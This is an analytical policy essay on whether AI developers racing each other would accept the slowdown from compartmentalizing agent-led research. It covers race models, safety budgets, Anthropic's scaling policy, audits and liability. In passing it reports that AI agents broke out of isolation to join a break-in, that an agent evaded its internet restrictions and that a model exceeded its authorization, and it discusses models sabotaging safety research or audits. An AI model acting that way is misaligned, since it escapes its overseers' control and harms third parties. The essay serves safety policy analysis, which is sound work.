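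Even an accurate measure of the share of work that Claude leads wouldn't show how much compartmentalization slows research or reduces capability. If a new rule made a person approve every step, that share would fall, but the research might take only slightly longer. The share could also stay the same while isolated agents repeated one another's experiments. And a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean research became 26% faster.

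Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI agents directed. These figures come from one week in July. The company acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of its focus on safety, and the figures don't show how fast the safety work progresses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies separately track how far they have automated safety research and capabilities research, which would be useful for this question.

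### What a public report would need

A useful report would let an outsider recalculate the cost and judge how far it applies. It would include:

- the research problems, the targets and the planned comparisons, fixed before the runs began;
- exactly what each restriction prevented, and which models the agents used;
- computing power, human hours and elapsed time for every arm;
- scores at the deadline and times to the target, including the runs that never reached it;
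- the number of runs in each arm and how much they varied;
- results on held-out tests and from expert graders, with detected cheating treated in all three ways;
- separate figures for safety research and capabilities research.

The developer could describe sensitive experiments in general terms and give the details to outside evaluators. If even that would reveal too much, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect some figures confidentially and publish totals for the industry.

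The report should also state in advance what the developer will do with the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how much research their AIs do, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). For example, a developer could commit to keeping any restriction that slows safety research by less than 10%.

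Outside evaluators would make the figures more credible. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. The terms of that access matter, since OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

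## Whether developers in a race will pay

A developer that compartmentalizes its research bears the cost of the delay, but much of the safety benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the restrictions cost the developer $50 million in sales and reduce the expected harm from its models by $500 million, of which $25 million would have fallen on the developer. The total benefit is ten times the cost, but the developer still loses $25 million by adopting the restrictions.

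The developer also avoids some rework if it later stops trusting a model, but that alone justifies only a small slowdown. A competitor without the restrictions may release a better model sooner.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

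A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Compartmentalization would be one of the precautions in *s*, since it makes a project safer but less likely to finish first. The parameter *μ* is how much capability matters compared with precautions. When *μ* is small, the teams are so close that whichever skips the most precautions wins, but when it is large, a strong team can be careful and still win.

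Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

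*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. The two teams would both be better off if they both took full precautions, because each would then have a 50% chance of a safe win instead of the 25% it has at the equilibrium.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 2.

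| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. Otherwise, more information and more teams usually raise the risk, but there are exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when everyone knows every team's capability than when each team knows only its own. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.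 Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of capability (*μ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Real developers are probably closest to the last column of the table, because public benchmarks show roughly where each of them stands. In that case, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, where *e* is 1, the leader gives up exactly its lead to take precautions.

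The model describes a single race with one winner, in which the teams can't make agreements. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the incentives may be better than people assume. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if you rush to build superintelligence and win, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your competitor rushes, you have reason to rush too. But if your competitor goes slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning is probably not worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate.

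If this is right, a developer might accept a slowdown when it is confident that its competitors have accepted it too. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that some competitors may not believe in the danger, and they would rush regardless of what the others did.

### What a limited budget buys

A developer can adopt compartmentalization in part. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can look for methods that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or try to persuade the developer to give up more.

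Redwood Research considers two situations. The developer may share the person's concerns but believe it must stay ahead of a competitor that is a year behind. Or the developer may be less concerned but willing to make concessions up to a fixed total cost, for example because valuable employees might otherwise quit. In both cases, the best approach is to choose the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost. The table shows how this might work for compartmentalization, using invented figures.

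| Restriction | Added time | Sabotage risk removed | Risk removed per 1% of added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model checks the code that loads data and computes scores | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Separate models grade the results of established tests | 3% | 15% | 5 |
| Agents can't see one another's findings | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| All agents run a year-old model | 80% | 25% | 0.3 |

A developer willing to accept a 5% delay would choose the first two restrictions and remove 45% of the risk, assuming the reductions can be added together. Isolating the agents as well would raise the total reduction to 65% and the delay to 20%. A developer that refuses a slowdown factor of 1.4 might therefore still accept the restrictions that protect it most.

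The budget can also change. Redwood Research argues that a developer making faster progress will spend more on safety if each gain is worth less to it than the last. This effect is weaker than it seems, because advances soon spread to competitors. Evidence about scheming also lets a developer accept longer delays when its models are likely to be scheming and shorter ones when they aren't.

This reasoning fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses the least burdensome measure that satisfies them. A regulator might insist on isolating the agents because access logs are easy to check. In the example, the developer would accept three times the delay for less than half the protection. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the ones its model describes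 well.

### Five levels of willingness

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to do. A fifth plan, E, covers the case where almost nobody makes an effort. The last column of the table expresses the time available for safety work as the equivalent amount of unrestricted work, assuming a slowdown factor of 1.4.

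| Plan | Who is willing | Time for safety work | Equivalent unrestricted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7.1 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 9 to 26 months |
| C | The leading company, which uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 1.4 to 6.4 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | No lead set aside | – |
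| E | Almost nobody | None | – |

According to a summary of the essay, Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and the gap reflects all the differences between the plans, not just the time available. Greenblatt recommends focusing on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

Under Plan C, compartmentalization is a serious sacrifice but still possible. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes for this plan that the leading company would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Whether any company would do so is disputed.

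Under Plan D, a developer would accept only the least burdensome restrictions. *Ten people on the inside* therefore recommends researching low-budget safety techniques now. But in the more recent Redwood Research essay, the author reports being less convinced by this approach than before and relatively more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

### How the price compares with developers' leads

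Leads at the top of the industry have been short. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took first place on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. A slowdown factor of 1.4 adds about five weeks to a three-month project and nearly five months to a year's work. If a developer waited for its compartmentalized research before building anything more capable, that slowdown would use up a seven-week lead on work that would normally take about four months. If the restrictions added 5% instead of 40%, the same lead would cover almost three years of work.

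But a company's lead can last longer than the seven weeks a model stayed in first place. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for another 98. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later. At the recent pace of progress, 0.3 points is about a week's improvement. The index also provides little information about unreleased models, which may give a developer a larger lead than the public can see.

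Losing first place for a month need not be a disaster for a company, though the race model treats it as one.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If all the American developers accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others. A seven-month lead over China would offset the delay on work that normally takes about a year and a half, if the slowdown made that work take 1.4 times as long.

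### What customers can see

Competition might also reward safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with models to elicit deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model scores the results. By these scores, models became substantially better aligned during 2025, even as they became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress but considers xAI "a different story altogether".

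Rinehart also relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies mostly become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier, so a society that stopped trying things would also stop learning. But Rinehart acknowledges that the trend might not continue when models become ten times as capable.

His argument is plausible for behaviour that customers or auditors notice. A company doesn't want to sell a model that deceives its users, and a published score lets companies compete to improve. But a customer can't tell from a model's good behaviour whether the agent that wrote its training code could also change the grades. If two models get the same audit score and one arrives five weeks earlier, most customers will probably choose the earlier one.

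Developers also can't learn from sabotage they don't notice. If a compromised model helped build the audit, the published score might improve while the danger grew. The competitive incentive would apply to compartmentalization only if outsiders could see which restrictions a developer uses. Business customers might then ask for those restrictions, as they already ask how suppliers protect confidential data.

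### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

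Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it published the new policy. It had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but thought that stronger ones might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, which weakened its case for collective action. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic said it could have made the promise easy to keep by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

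In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions, which depend on its competitors. The promises apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay until it matches their overall standard.

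Anthropic's policy resembles both theories of the race. Anthropic will slow down when it has a lead, but not so much that it falls behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It will also cooperate if the other developers do, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. In the most likely case, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

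Anthropic's policy also recommends that the whole industry use some combination of internal compartmentalization, code review, monitoring, and evidence that models can't or won't commit sabotage, to keep untrustworthy models from committing serious sabotage. A developer could follow this recommendation with good monitoring and hardly any compartments. Anthropic expects to meet the standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

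Anthropic recommends the same measures "to a greater degree" once AIs can automate AI research, because the models might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety. Its own plans for that stage include central records of all important development work, better security, alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports, but no specific commitment to compartmentalize research. Records and tests presumably slow research less than compartments do, so one would expect a developer with a limited safety budget to favor them.

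### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's August report on the attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their actions, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

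On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company reported that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers. Anthropic was therefore willing to stop some work even when the policy's promises about competitors didn't require it to.

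In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reports that the pause was triggered by an agent in training that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

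A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so it gave up one version and some months of sales but not the product line.

These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes accept a delay. The September pause is the best evidence, because OpenAI made its end depend on safeguards rather than a date. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also significant because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any public release.

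But a pause is easier to accept than compartmentalization. A two-week pause delays a developer as much as making a five-week project take 1.4 times as long. A developer that accepted two weeks of delay every year could instead adopt restrictions that add about 4% to its work, for the same total delay. Compartments that slow research by 40% would do so every week, including the weeks when nothing went wrong.

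The pauses of August and September also followed incidents that had harmed or alarmed outsiders, or could have. After a public break-in, losing trust by continuing as before might hurt a company more than the delay from a pause. A company faces no such pressure when a model quietly spoils safety research. In August, both leading companies were restricting their work at about the same time, so either was less likely to fall behind the other.

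OpenAI's August decision to limit Astra to more secure research environments was closer to a standing restriction. The decision suggests that developers will accept such restrictions if most of the affected work can move to other models.

### Agreements on pace

An agreement would solve the problem most directly, since no developer would fall behind by slowing down if all the others did too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress. But Anthropic adopted only one of his proposals on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

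Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about national regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments already make companies in aviation and nuclear power prove that their products are safe, and he thinks AI developers should face requirements at least as detailed, with a neutral third party certifying that they meet them. A national rule would stop American companies from undercutting one another, but it would not remove competition with China.

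*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends a much longer delay, with the American and Chinese governments postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But it does not predict that they will. Ten years would be enough time for even heavily restricted research. One commenter objects that someone might discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which would make limits on large data centres ineffective. Another doubts that the agreement could survive such a discovery, because each government could run the new AI in secret. An agreement to compartmentalize research would be even harder to verify from outside than a limit on data centres, since it depends on what thousands of agents can see inside a company.

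### Evaluators and audits

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check whether it uses the restrictions it claims to use, and tell competitors and customers what they find. This wouldn't make up for the delay the restrictions cause, but it would help with the stag hunt, because each developer could be more confident that the others were cooperating.

However, the race model suggests that if evaluators also reveal how capable each developer's unreleased models are, the leaders may find that they are closer together than they thought and cut their precautions. Learning about one another's precautions could have the opposite effect, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't study this. Evaluators might therefore do the most good by publishing details of a developer's restrictions and keeping its capabilities confidential.

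Anthropic's policy gives outsiders only limited control. It requires an external review when a model passes the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public version of its risk report. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and another company official decide whether to proceed. If their decision relies heavily on arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, the company's board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

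Mandatory audits would have more force, especially if a developer couldn't use a model for research without passing. Compartmentalization suits audits in one respect, because an auditor can check whether an agent had access to a file more easily than whether it has hidden aims. But Redwood Research warns that assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. A developer might pass by keeping tidy access records even if its staff approved every request without reading it.

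Redwood Research also doubts that a government would cap the risk and let companies find the cheapest way to stay below it. It expects companies to run perhaps a 10% or 20% annual risk of an AI takeover. A government that believed those figures would probably do something far more drastic than set a limit.

### Liability and cheaper methods

Legal liability would make the developer pay for more of the harm it causes. In the invented example at the start, the developer would accept the restrictions if it expected to bear at least a tenth of the harm they prevent, instead of a twentieth. Liability could work reasonably well for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim knows who did it. It would work badly for sabotaged safety research, because people may never discover the sabotage and a court may not be able to trace a later disaster to it. Liability also fails for the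 largest harms, because nobody could sue after human extinction and a company can't pay more than it is worth.

Compartmentalization methods that sacrifice less speed or capability would help under any of these arrangements, and they are the only change that doesn't require a developer to care more about safety or a government to act. Examples include well-placed interfaces between steps and a second model that checks only the most sensitive code. The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that restrictions slowing research by a few percent are realistic even in a race, but a lasting 40% slowdown would probably require a rule or agreement that also bound competitors.

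Under its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. The company won't necessarily delay its models in the meantime. A developer that found a way to compartmentalize research with little loss of speed or capability, and published how much it lost, would therefore give at least one competitor a reason to copy the method.
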